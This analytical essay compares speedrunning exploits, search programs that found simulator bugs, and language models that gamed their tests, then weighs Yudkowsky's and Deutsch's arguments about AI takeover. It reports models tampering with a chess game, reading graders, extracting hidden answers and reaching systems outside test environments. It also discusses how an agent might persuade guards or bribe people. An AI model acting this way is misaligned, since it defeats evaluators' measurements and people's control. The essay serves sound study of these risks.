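Players do most of their searching in an emulator, and TASVideos describes the main tools. Save states let the player go back and correct any mistake, even one that wasted only a fraction of a second, and frame advance runs the game one picture at a time. RAM Search finds values in the game's memory, and RAM Watch displays them. To find the byte that holds Mario's position, for example, a player can move him right and discard every byte that didn't go up, then move him left and discard every byte that didn't go down. A few rounds of this usually leave only a handful of candidates.

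Players also *disassemble* games, which means translating the bytes on a cartridge back into a readable list of instructions. They can then look for a fault without waiting for it to happen, or work out the cause of one that somebody found by accident.

Even with these tools, the work is slow. Karnofsky quotes the maker of a tool-assisted run of *Mega Man 2*, an action game, on how it came about. The maker's trick for one stage needed three copies of an item, and another player, Bisqwit, used an automatic search to do it with two. A Japanese player, cstrakm, found that pressing left and then right in the first possible frame made some flying enemies disappear. TaoTao saved 12 frames on another stage, and pirohiko saved 112, or nearly two seconds, with a different method. One discovery came from trying odd positions when bored. The maker was stuck on one stage for a year and on another for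 almost as long.

The finished run beat the previous one by 28.21 seconds. It was the sixth run of the game on the site, and there was still a lot left to find. By the time Karnofsky wrote, later runs had removed about another minute.

Using a trick takes much less work than finding it. According to *The Gold Split #18*, a tool-assisted run can take weeks, months or years to make. But once the method is public, other players can learn it. Speed Demos Archive reports that many of its ordinary speedruns use techniques that first appeared in tool-assisted ones.

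### What a save state is worth

Suppose a route needs ten tricks in a row, and each works one time in ten. With a save state after each success, the player needs ten attempts per trick on average, or about 100 in all. Without save states, any failure sends the player back to the start. The chance of getting all ten tricks in one run is one in ten billion, so the player needs about ten billion runs on average.

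Most of those runs end at the first trick, but this saves little time. If each attempt at a trick takes a minute, the player with save states finishes in 100 minutes, and the player without them needs about 21,000 years.

In general, if there are *n* tricks and each works with probability *p*, the player needs *n/p* attempts with save states and (1/*p*)ⁿ full runs without them. The difference depends heavily on *p*. This table counts attempts at single tricks, for a route of ten:

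| Chance that each trick works | Average attempts with a save state after each success | Average attempts when every failure means starting over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | About 11 billion |
| 1 in 2 | 20 | 2,046 |
| 9 in 10 | About 11 | About 19 |

The last row shows how people can perform tricks on a real console that they discovered in an emulator. They practise each one from a save state until it nearly always works, and can then do it without restarts.

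A save state is also only one way to keep earlier successes when a later step fails. A burglar who has copied the front door key still has it after failing to open the safe. The figure of ten billion applies only if one failure undoes all the earlier steps.

The calculation also assumes that the player knows which ten tricks to try and can tell when one has worked. Someone without that knowledge faces a much larger search. The Nintendo controller has eight buttons, so there are 256 combinations per frame, and the number of possible input sequences for a single second of play has 145 digits. Restarts help little in a search that large unless there is some way to tell which states are worth returning to.

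*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes Go-Explore, a program built to deal with this problem. It keeps an archive of the game states it has reached, grouping those whose screens look alike. It repeatedly chooses a state from the archive, restores the game to that state, takes up to 100 random actions, and stores anything new. The researchers tested it on games for the Atari 2600 console. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare, Go-Explore averaged 43,791 after a second stage of training. The best earlier program had scored 11,618 and the average human 4,753. In *Pitfall*, where earlier programs had scored nothing under the same conditions, it averaged 6,954.

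Another test used a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only when it succeeded. A standard learning program earned no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves. A program that got a bonus for reaching rarely visited states found only a fraction as many states as Go-Explore, even after 50 times as much training.

These results don't isolate the value of restarts, because Go-Explore also has its own way of choosing where to return. A version that had extra information about rooms and keys, but had to play its way back to each state, still beat the average human at *Montezuma's Revenge* with 97,728 points. The version that restored states averaged 1,731,645 with similar information, though the two differed in other ways.

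Go-Explore has a second stage of training because the sequences it finds may fail if the game behaves slightly differently the next time. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) gives a more extreme example, a crude search program called the Brute, which relies on a game repeating itself exactly. In an earlier test, the Brute reportedly beat the best learning program of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games. It failed when the researchers added small random disturbances.

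Old games therefore help the searcher in three ways:

- They are deterministic. Even their random events are the same if the player gives the same inputs at the same times, as TASVideos explains, so players can choose their luck.
- Anyone can copy and reset them. Players in different countries can work on identical machines, and a failed attempt costs only time.
- They don't respond to being studied. A cartridge has the same faults after a million failed attempts as it had before the first, whereas Blizzard could change *Overwatch* once it noticed what players were doing.

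### Knowledge from outside the game

Bailey recommended speedrun glitches on LessWrong as a picture of strong optimisation. He meant ability that is roughly human or slightly beyond it, such as a group of smart people doing what none of them could do alone. The *Mega Man 2* run fits that description well.

One reader objected that these glitches rest on knowledge from outside the game, and that the comparison would work only if the world were a simulation and the AI could somehow get out of it. Another answered that learning programs manage without such knowledge, and also gave chess endgame databases as an example.

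Chess endgame databases are a poor example of unintended moves because, although they contain wins that surprise grandmasters, every move in them is legal. Programmers build them by working backwards from checkmate through every position with a few pieces, which requires an exact statement of the rules.

The point about learning programs is stronger, but it answers only part of the objection. Speedrunners get both knowledge and control from outside the game. They can read disassembled code and a display of the memory, and they can stop the game, copy it and start it again. A learning program might not need the knowledge but still depend completely on the control.

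### A bug found from the screen and the score

In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter tested a simple *evolution strategy*, a search method from the 1970s, on eight Atari games. A neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers received the last few screen images and chose a joystick movement. In each round, the search made 798 variants of the network by adding small random changes, and each variant played the game. The next network was a weighted average of the 50 highest-scoring variants. The search used only those scores and had no access to the game's code.

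In *Q\*bert*, the player jumps between the platforms of a pyramid. One trained network completed the first level and then began to jump around, apparently at random. The game failed to advance to the second level, and the platforms blinked while the score climbed to nearly a million. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the previous best score by a program as around 24,000. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

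A program given only the screen and the score found something people had missed for decades, so the reader who pointed to learning programs was right about the knowledge needed.

The search took a lot of computation, though. The researchers trained three networks per game, each for ten hours on 400 processors. Training could run for thousands of rounds, and a thousand rounds would take 798,000 games. Only one of the three *Q\*bert* networks averaged more than 17,000 points, and even that one scored low in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions.

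The bug also raised the score immediately, so the search could detect it. If it had opened a hidden room without changing the score, the method would not have selected for networks that triggered it.

The search found a second trick in *Q\*bert*, in which the player's character jumps off the pyramid and an enemy follows and dies. Published accounts differ on why this works. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the character loses a life, but that the points for the enemy are enough to earn a new one. Lehman and colleagues write that a known bug keeps the game from counting the lost life. If the first account is right, every part of the program may have worked as its designers intended, and only the combination was unplanned.

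### An opponent that adapts

*Q\*bert* never changed in response to the search. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes programs trained against opponents that were also learning. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. From then on, the hiders earned a point at each step if no seeker could see any of them and lost one otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. Neither team got points for touching the objects.

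| Games played, roughly | What the programs learned |
|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |

The programs could ride boxes because they moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator applied it whether or not they were on the ground. A seeker on top of a box could hold it and push itself along, taking the box with it. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, says it hadn't known that its environment allowed some of the strategies. Inverse reports another exploit, in which players removed the ramps from the game by pushing them through the outer walls at certain angles.

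The hiders then learned to defend against the exploit by locking all the boxes before building a shelter. Baker and colleagues note that the hiders' reward still kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often had too little time to lock everything.

Inverse quotes Baker as saying that around 4,000 games ran in parallel and that training took less than five days. If each game took a minute, a single group playing without a break would need more than 700 years to reach the box-riding stage. The researchers found that with too little data per update, the agents never learned to lock the ramps. Hiders and seekers had the same millions of games in which to learn from their losses.

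### Exploits in other simulators

Lehman and colleagues collected stories from researchers who evolve programs or simulated creatures, and selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. They were looking for surprises, so the collection doesn't measure how often a search finds an exploit, but it does show how varied the exploits are.

In one experiment, a program had to control the brakes for aircraft landing on a carrier. It found that an enormous braking force made a number in the simulator overflow, so the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero and gave a perfect score. In another, the simulator calculated movement in short time steps. Simulated swimmers twitched small body parts so quickly that the calculation errors accumulated and gave them energy they had not generated. A search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put all the atoms at the same point in space. After physicists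 corrected the model, the search found another arrangement that broke a different physical law.

These solutions worked only because the simulators were wrong. A real aircraft with those brakes would be torn apart. The collection is good evidence that a search will find differences between a simulator and its designers' intentions, but the simulator bugs are not evidence of loopholes in physics itself.

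With a good enough model, most of the failed attempts can happen in simulation. Antoine Cully and colleagues used a simulator to find thousands of ways for a six-legged robot to walk, in case some of its legs broke. They expected no solution for walking without any foot touching the ground, but the search found one in which the robot turned over and walked on its elbows. A damaged robot could then use the gaits found in simulation to adapt in under two minutes, with only a few trials in the real world.

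In another story, Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to remove any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. He tested each mutant separately, but the programs evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying during the test. He closed that route by making the test inputs resemble the normal ones. The programs then evolved to do the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some of them passed the test by chance. The problem ended only when he measured copying rates directly in the normal environment and removed fast copiers as they appeared.

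### Language models that exploit their tests

The programs in these experiments started with no knowledge of games or software, whereas language models start with a great deal. Developers also often train language models further on problems with automatic scoring. These models may need far fewer attempts at a new task because much of the search has already been done before they begin it.

In an early example, a 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, some models told to beat a chess program tampered with the game instead of playing better moves. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, cite this study but point out that it covers only one toy setting. They built eight settings, each with an action that scores well but that developers or users wouldn't want. In one, a model has to complete a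 list of tasks, but the file for one task is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed this, read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist.

All the leading models the researchers tested exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often. The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after *reinforcement learning* on reasoning problems, which rewards answers that score well. The training raised the rate of exploitation by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The increase may have been larger in coding because much of the training used coding problems, where the models could have practised similar exploits.

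The study is better evidence of whether models are willing to use an exploit than of whether they can find one. The researchers chose exploits that require little ability, so that weaker models could use them too. In several settings the loophole is barely hidden. For example, the instructions for one multiple-choice question state which wrong answer will get the most points.

More demanding tasks are a better test of the ability to find an exploit. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

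METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores such attempts:

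| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's normal practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

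METR's usual figure of 11.3 hours estimates what the model can do with permitted methods. The 270-hour figure in the last row also counts successes by other methods the model found, such as extracting the answer. Extracting the answer doesn't produce the software that the task asked for, so the last row doesn't show that the model can do nearly seven weeks of human work.

The model found these exploits while working on the tasks. It didn't need the hundreds of thousands of games that the *Q\*bert* network did, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much similar practice it had in training. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents in 2026 in which AI agents under test had reached systems outside their test environments.

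### Software, laboratories and people

An agent with its own copy of a program is much like a player with an emulator. It can stop the program, copy it, read it and fail any number of times without anyone noticing. If the program runs on somebody else's computers, the agent can't restore an earlier state, its failed attempts may leave records, and the owner can fix the bug.

The agent may be able to search on a copy and use only the finished method on the real system, as speedrunners do when they move from an emulator to a console. This works only if the copy matches the real system. OnehundredthCoin's cartridge-swapping run worked in an emulator but crashed on a real console because the two handled one leftover value differently. After a mismatch like that on a live system, the agent might not get another attempt.

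In a laboratory, the material under study doesn't react to being studied. A crystal won't change its structure because a chemist has found a way to split it. But copying and resetting are harder than on a computer. A biologist can freeze part of a culture and return to it later, which is fairly close to a save state, but a destroyed instrument has to be replaced. Samples also differ, as Adrian Thompson found when his evolved circuit did worse on another part of the same chip. Experiments can also be slower to repeat. A computer can play 4,000 games of hide-and-seek at once, but an experimenter can't shorten the day a culture takes to grow.

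Simulation can reduce the real-world testing a search needs, as it did for the walking robot. How much it helps depends on how accurately the simulator models the moves the search finds, and searches tend to find moves that the simulator models wrongly. Someone then has to test those moves in a real experiment. Go-Explore and hide-and-seek ran entirely in simulators, so their results can't be used to estimate how many real experiments an agent would need.

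People are the hardest to search by trial and error. Nobody can copy a person or reset them to the moment before a failed attempt, and the same approach may work one day and fail the next. People also remember failed attempts. Suppose an attempt to persuade a guard has a one-in-ten chance of success. If the guard forgot each failure, an agent that kept trying would almost certainly succeed. If each failure halves the next attempt's chance of success, the agent's chance of ever succeeding is only about 19%, however long it keeps trying.

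An agent can get around this by approaching many people at once, since a trick that works on one stranger in a thousand will work on about ten out of ten thousand. It can also keep some of what it gains, because a password or a payment from one person stays useful after the next person refuses. The estimate of ten depends on the strangers not talking to each other. In an office of twenty people, one may mention the odd request to the others over lunch.

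## Whether the physical world has a rulebook

The third step of the argument about games and the world is that the physical world has workings but no written rules. The fourth is that a capable agent can therefore use everything those workings allow. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* gives "The world isn't a giant chess game" as a reason for calm. People who find the argument alarming have more specific claims in mind, and these differ a good deal.

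### Rich domains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would endanger humanity, puts the point in terms of *domains*, or kinds of problem. He calls a domain *rich*, relative to the intelligence of the people judging it, to the extent that two things are true:

1. The possible strategies are too many and too irregular for those people to search through and find all the best ones.
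2. What they know about the domain's mechanics doesn't easily give them a firm bound, which would show that some event can't happen or that some goal is out of reach.

His examples run from logical tic-tac-toe, where nothing exists but the grid and the players, through logical chess and logical go to real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the internet and the real world. Real-world tic-tac-toe comes after logical go because the players can do more than draw noughts and crosses. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. We can no longer safely predict a draw if the perfect player can use its own circuits as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch the person in the face.

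Yudkowsky claims that almost all real-world problems are in rich domains, or might be for all anyone knows, because most things in the world affect many other things. He admits that "almost all" and "might be" are imprecise, so he adds a number. He thinks that if a superintelligence has options more complicated than reporting what follows from the standard axioms of set theory, people should give at least a one-in-three chance that it is *cognitively uncontainable*. People can't hold all the possible strategies of a cognitively uncontainable agent in their minds, or predict sharply what it can and can't do.

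The one-in-three figure expresses observers' uncertainty, not the chance that the system wins or even that a winning strategy exists. It also partly reflects caution, since Yudkowsky recommends assuming that a smarter mind could exploit the tiniest loophole in people's reasoning about their own safety. An engineer could sensibly plan on that assumption without believing that the loophole exists.

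The argument that everything affects everything else is weaker. Yudkowsky gives gravity as an example, and a person weighing 70 kilograms does pull on a 50-gram chess king a metre away, with a force of about 0.2 billionths of a newton. But friction with the board can resist roughly 0.15 newtons, more than half a billion times as much, so a player's gravity will never move the king.

### Technology near the physical limits

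Yudkowsky also wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. In the book's online answer to *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they accept that it is hard to predict which technologies a superintelligence would develop, but think it is easier to predict that those technologies would run close to the physical limits. Their speculative examples include tiny molecular machines and artificial ribosomes (ribosomes build proteins in cells), which human researchers are already trying to make.

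This forecast doesn't require anything to break the laws of physics. The online page for chapter 6 of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lists the complaint that it does among those the book answers. But the forecast is only about where development ends up, so it doesn't describe what an agent that has just started can do.

### Deutsch's principle

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the quantum theory of computation, makes the most general claim. Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity*, uses the example of a simple fusion reactor. Present technology can't produce one, but physicists are confident that no law forbids it, so he concludes that it can only be a matter of knowing how. The newsletter post *Travelling at the speed of light* quotes his general principle: for every transformation of physical objects, either the laws of nature forbid it or people could achieve it with the right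 knowledge. His argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that no law forbids some transformation, but that technology could never achieve it, whatever anyone knew.
2. This permanent failure would be a regularity in nature, and people could test it.
3. Every regularity in nature has an explanation.
4. The explanation would be a law of nature or a consequence of one, so the laws would forbid the transformation after all.

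In the podcast interview *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), the writer Sam Harris asked Deutsch whether this was a clever tautology, like the argument that a perfect being must exist because existing is part of being perfect. Deutsch replied that his argument rests on explanation. He said that if it failed, something supernatural would control the universe, or the laws of nature wouldn't explain what happens, but he added that nobody can prove this. The argument depends mostly on its third step, which someone can reject if they think that some regularities have no explanation.

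Even if it is true, the principle implies less about agents than it seems to, because of how Deutsch defines "possible". In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) defines a *task* by its starting states and the results that should follow from them. A *constructor* is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, such as a factory or a catalyst. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or on how well that thing could keep its ability to do so. *Constructor theory of time* (2025) uses much the same definition and adds that if a task is possible, so is a constructor for it.

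The definition doesn't require anyone to have the constructor or the materials to build one. Deutsch calls the version of a task that includes getting the materials and building the constructor *pharaonic*, after the biblical pharaoh who made the Israelites find their own materials for bricks. Whether a pharaonic task is possible depends partly on local conditions. He describes a lack of knowledge or wealth as a "parochial" obstacle, which doesn't make a task impossible. A task can be possible even if nothing in the universe ever performs it. In an Edge conversation, Deutsch (2012) says that the laws of constructor theory are about whether something can be done, not how to do it.

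### Physics as the rulebook

An obvious objection to the third step is that physics is the rulebook. Physicists have written down many of the world's laws, and nothing departs from them, so they seem to confine an agent in the world just as the rules of chess confine a chess program.

A game rule still holds when a player breaks it, whereas a real exception to a supposed law of physics shows that the law is false. If a player moves a bishop straight ahead, the arbiter can enforce the rule about bishops. In the 1920s, experiments on beta decay, a type of radioactivity, seemed to show that an atomic nucleus lost more energy than the products of the decay carried away. Either energy conservation was false or physicists had missed some of the energy. Wolfgang Pauli guessed that an undetected particle was carrying it away, and physicists soon needed that particle to explain other observations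 too. Other experiments on beta decay contradicted a different principle, that a physical process and its mirror image follow the same laws, and physicists gave that principle up.

Deutsch links the idea of laws as instructions to an old picture in which God gives commands and invisible angels carry them out. Philosophers disagree about what should replace that picture. Some think laws of nature are only summaries of what happens, but Deutsch thinks they also limit what anyone could cause to happen. An isolated crystal, for example, keeps both its total energy and the arrangement of its atoms. Someone with the right equipment could rearrange the atoms, but nobody could change the crystal's energy without transferring energy to or from something else.

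On both views, the laws of physics describe mechanics, so the third step still holds. The objection does correct a careless reading of that step, that having no rulebook means having no limits. Physical limits are stricter than the rules of any game because nobody can waive them.

### Glitches without a design

A second objection is that a glitch is a departure from an intended design. If nobody designed physics, it can't have glitches, and the lesson of speedrunning doesn't apply to it. The comparison seems especially weak for arbitrary code execution. A player who rewrites the memory of *Super Mario World* can change what happens when Mario touches a mushroom, but rearranging atoms doesn't change how atoms behave.

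This is right about the laws themselves. Someone who thinks the universe is a computer simulation might disagree, but would first need evidence that such a computer exists.

It is less convincing about the things that exist under those laws. Living cells come closest to arbitrary code execution. Deutsch describes the ribosome and its helper molecules as a programmable constructor, because they build whichever protein a strand of RNA specifies. When the polio virus infects a cell, it brings its own RNA, and the cell's ribosomes use it to build the virus's proteins. A cell has some defences against foreign RNA, but the ribosome itself will read the virus's strand much as the processor of an old console executes a table of shell positions. This shows that something in nature can run instructions from outside without any programmer having made a mistake, though it isn't strictly a glitch, since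 evolution doesn't intend anything. The ribosome also has the same kind of limit as the console, because it can only join amino acids, whatever the RNA specifies.

The things people make have designs, but every layer of a device depends on the layer beneath it, down to materials whose behaviour nobody chose. Devices can therefore have many glitches even if physics itself has none.

People's beliefs about the world can leave a similar gap. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, said, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen (2023) uses the story in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* to show how absurd the bomb would seem to somebody who had never heard of nuclear weapons, since it destroys a city by bringing together two inert lumps of material, each small enough for one person to carry.

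The bomb behaved as nature allows and contradicted only Leahy's model of explosives. A model differs slightly from a design. Designers are still right about what they wanted a locked door to do even if it slides open, but an expert who says a bomb can't explode is wrong if it does, and other people will change their minds. Gaps between people's models and the world close as people learn, and they are probably rarer in basic physics, which experimenters have tested heavily, than in people's understanding of bodies, markets or crowds.

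### What physics rules out

Others object that physics sets firm limits, which people overlook when they talk of endless options. In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Roberts complains that extreme AI scenarios deal with what is logically possible rather than physically possible. AI systems are physical objects, so the physical limits of computation apply to any superintelligence.

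Conservation of energy is the clearest of these bounds. Deutsch gives the example of turning a mass *m* of hydrogen into a larger mass *M* of gold. Einstein's relation between mass and energy implies that this takes at least (*M* − *m*)*c*² of energy, however clever the method, where *c* is the speed of light. Making two kilograms of gold from one kilogram of hydrogen would need about 25 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost $1.25 billion at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

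But the same law also permits some very destructive things. Nielsen calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne nuclear explosion, about 4 trillion joules, would cost around $50,000 as electricity. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, and almost none of that paid for the energy in a bomb. Someone looking only at energy budgets in 1940 would have had no reason to rule the bomb out.

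The speed of light is an equally firm limit. A signal to the far side of the Earth and back travels about 40,000 kilometres, so a reply takes at least 0.13 seconds. Most people take longer than that to press a button when a lamp comes on.

Some computations would also take too long for any machine. A common kind of encryption uses a key of 128 binary digits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A computer that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Researchers have looked for decades without finding a much faster method, but no one has proved that there isn't one. An intruder may not need to search for the key, though, if its owner has written it on a piece of paper.

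Chaos limits prediction because it makes small errors grow rapidly. Suppose the error in an object's predicted position doubles every second, and the prediction becomes useless once the error reaches a metre. Someone who measures the starting position to within a millimetre can predict about 10 seconds ahead. Measuring it a million times more accurately extends this only to about 30 seconds.

Control can be much easier than prediction. If the same person can measure the object every second and push it back into place, the error stays within about two millimetres. An agent that can't forecast a chaotic system may still be able to steer it if it can push on the system somehow. It may also be able to arrange things so that the chaotic part doesn't matter.

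These bounds show that the world isn't rich with respect to every goal. Deutsch compares two explanations of why a perpetual motion machine doesn't work. One is that its axle exerts too little torque on the wheel, and an inventor who knows only this may waste years on better axles. The other is that the machine would violate a conservation law, which rules out every axle. People can therefore be confident that a superintelligence won't build such a machine, even if they can't imagine most of what it might try. Yudkowsky's definition allows for this, because a domain can be rich even if only some of the goals that matter lack a bound.

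Richness also depends on who is judging. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to somebody in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. They would understand running cold river water over nearby surfaces, but they wouldn't recognise the sketch as a solution, because they lack the facts that explain why it works. An engineer today would find the sketch routine. Knowledge can also rule out options. Nobody had a good reason to reject perpetual motion before physicists understood energy.

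This makes it hard to say how strange a superintelligence's inventions would look. Its engines and power lines would obey the same physical laws as ours, so they might resemble things people have already considered. That seems a reasonable guess for power stations, where a few well-tested laws determine most of what matters, but it is much less safe for molecular biology or persuasion, where people can state few firm limits.

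### An island as soft as cheese

The strongest objection to the fourth step is that, even if all of this is true, physics allows far more than any particular agent can do. Harris put a version of it to Deutsch in which two surgeons are on an island with a friend who has appendicitis. They know everything about removing an appendix, but they have no instruments, and everything on the island is as soft as cheese.

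Deutsch agreed that it could easily be that no knowledge on that island would save the friend. He counted this as a restriction that the laws of physics impose because people are in particular places at particular times. He said the same about reaching the nearest star within a year, which people on Earth can't do but somebody who started closer could.

His answer saves the principle only by including the agent's situation in the question. The passage in his book is about transformations "in a given time with given resources". Removing an appendix is possible without those limits, but these two people cannot do it on this island before the appendix bursts. Checking an agent's plan only against the general laws of physics therefore leaves out the conditions that matter most.

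Deutsch gave another example, though he didn't intend it as a difficulty. Speaking from Oxford in December, he said that without technology he would die there within hours, whatever he did. The laws of physics permit warm clothes in Oxford, and he knows more about those laws than almost anyone, but he wouldn't have the materials or the time to make them.

In a related point about dangerous discoveries, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread magnesium sand, each grain coated in a thin layer of magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so fire would be almost unknown there. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a little oxygen and an intense spark could start a fire that consumed everything in its path. The same spark in a desert on Earth would do nothing. What an agent can do therefore depends on the materials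 around it as well as on the laws of physics.

The usual reply is that an agent's options can grow, because it can use what it has to get tools, money, helpers or information, and then use those to get more. Deutsch defines an entity's *wealth* as everything it could do without creating new knowledge, which fits this reply well. An agent that learns quickly would add to its wealth quickly, and in his view almost every physically possible transformation would come about through somebody's knowledge.

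This is a good reply to anyone who treats today's options as permanent. But growth needs a starting point, and finding each new option takes time and effort. In the same interview, Deutsch describes how a nearly empty region of space between galaxies could become the home of an advanced civilisation. A machine sweeps up the hydrogen, turns it into heavier elements, and makes the materials for a space station, which then supports people. Someone who already has the knowledge must build the first machine and send it there.

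The principle applies to people as much as to AI, including anyone who wants to stop the agent. Deutsch thinks an AI could differ from people only in knowledge, speed and memory, and that people could eventually get the same improvements through implants. Harris worries that the AI might get them first. The laws of physics don't determine which of them is right.

### Ways to win a chess match

A chess game makes the difference between the sets of options easier to see. Yudkowsky lists things that someone playing chess in the real world could do to win. Suppose a grandmaster who has given up a queen is losing an in-person match, with a prize at stake and an arbiter watching. The grandmaster has some cash and a bag of sweets, but no weapon or special equipment.

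| Way of winning, or of getting the prize | Do the rules permit it? | Is it available to the grandmaster? | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play a move likely to fool this opponent | Yes | Yes | Knowledge of how the opponent thinks |
| Make the opponent's memory fail | Yes, if only by playing an unfamiliar opening | Yes | A position the opponent once studied and has half forgotten |
| Annoy the opponent | No | Yes | A habit that the arbiter doesn't notice |
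| Bribe the opponent with sweets, or with wins in future games | No | Perhaps | An opponent who cares more about these than about the prize |
| Bribe the arbiter | No | Perhaps | Enough cash and a corrupt arbiter |
| Switch pieces on the board | No | Perhaps | A moment when nobody is looking, and no record of the position |
| Drug the opponent | No | No | A drug, and access to the opponent's drink |
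| Shoot the opponent | No | No | A gun, and some way to collect the prize afterwards |
| Sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated | No | No | Access to the cameras and the skill to fake the evidence |
| Turn badly designed circuits into a radio, get online, build a smarter agent, and have it remake the world with molecular machines | No | No | Every link in the chain |
| Get what the prize was for in some other way | Yes, if the way is lawful | Yes | For a player who wants money, perhaps a few weeks of work |

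Only the options in the first two rows and the last row are permitted. The grandmaster can also annoy the opponent, and might manage a bribe or a switched piece, so more options are available than are permitted. This supports the weaker conclusion of the fourth step, that a result derived from permitted moves doesn't limit what a player can do in the room.

The drug, the gun and the cameras are physically possible but not available to this player. A player who had brought a sedative would have one more option, though the laws of chess and physics would be the same. An offline program that can only send moves to an assistant would have almost none of the options in the table. Connecting it to the internet and giving it a bank account would make several of them available.

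The radio plan may not be physically possible from start to finish. The evolved circuits that acted as radios only received a signal, and logging on to a network requires much more than that. As for the molecular machines, Deutsch lists "molecular assemblers", along with controlled fusion and immortality, among the tasks whose possibility people dispute. He thinks the people in these disputes argue more from intuition than from science.

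Plans like this one look more plausible than they should because possible steps combine more easily than available ones. Deutsch conjectures a *composition principle*, under which a network of possible tasks is itself a possible task if the result of each task is a suitable starting point for the next. No such principle holds for available options. Suppose the grandmaster has €500, and both the opponent and the arbiter would take a bribe of €400. The grandmaster can bribe either of them but not both. Other steps use up time or trust, and a player caught switching pieces won't get to try the next idea. A long plan may therefore be unavailable even if each of its steps is available on its own.

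### The full action space

It is tempting to say that a chess program has only the legal moves, while an agent in the physical world has the full action space. The phrase sounds precise, but its meaning can change in the middle of an argument:

1. The grandmaster isn't limited to legal moves, so the full action space is open to the grandmaster.
2. The full action space includes everything the laws of physics allow.
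3. So everything the laws of physics allow is open to the grandmaster.

In the first line, the phrase has to mean the available options, because the evidence is things like sweets and bribes, while in the second it means the physically possible ones. Neither line is false when read this way, but the conclusion is false of someone who can't get hold of a sedative. The mistake is harder to notice when the agent is a superintelligence, because nobody has a clear list of the options it would have, and it is easy to confuse unknown options with unlimited ones.

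A version of the claim that keeps to one meaning would be:

An agent in the physical world can take any action available to it, whether or not a rule permits that action. Its options may include some that observers haven't thought of and can't rule out, and it can use some options to gain others. The laws of physics set the outer limit. How close the agent gets to that limit depends on its knowledge, body, tools, energy and time, and on what others do.

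Yudkowsky's one-in-three figure fits this version unchanged, because it was always about what observers can foresee. Deutsch's principle sets the outer limit. The forecast by Yudkowsky and Soares also needs a reason to think that a particular agent could get from its first available options to technology near that limit before anyone stopped it.

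## Rules that exist because people enforce them

Even if the physical world has no rulebook, people have written many rules. A grandmaster who takes the prize by force can be prosecuted for theft. Anyone who wants to run a factory needs contracts, property, licences and people authorised to sign things. Someone can therefore object that the third step of the argument is true of atoms but misleading about most of what an ambitious agent would want to do.

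The usual reply is that these rules work only through people. A law against theft changes what police officers, judges and shop assistants do when they find out about a theft, but it doesn't physically stop a thief. For an agent choosing what to do, the law is therefore a fact about how others are likely to behave. Gwern's *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* gives a strong version of this view, in which permission and authority are imaginary and guards are just a way of running the rule "if laminated plastic, allow in" without a computer. The essayist Karlsson makes the milder argument that companies and governments present themselves as machines, but a bureaucracy is only people and files, and a caller who asks for a supervisor can often get around the procedure.

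### Rules as forecasts

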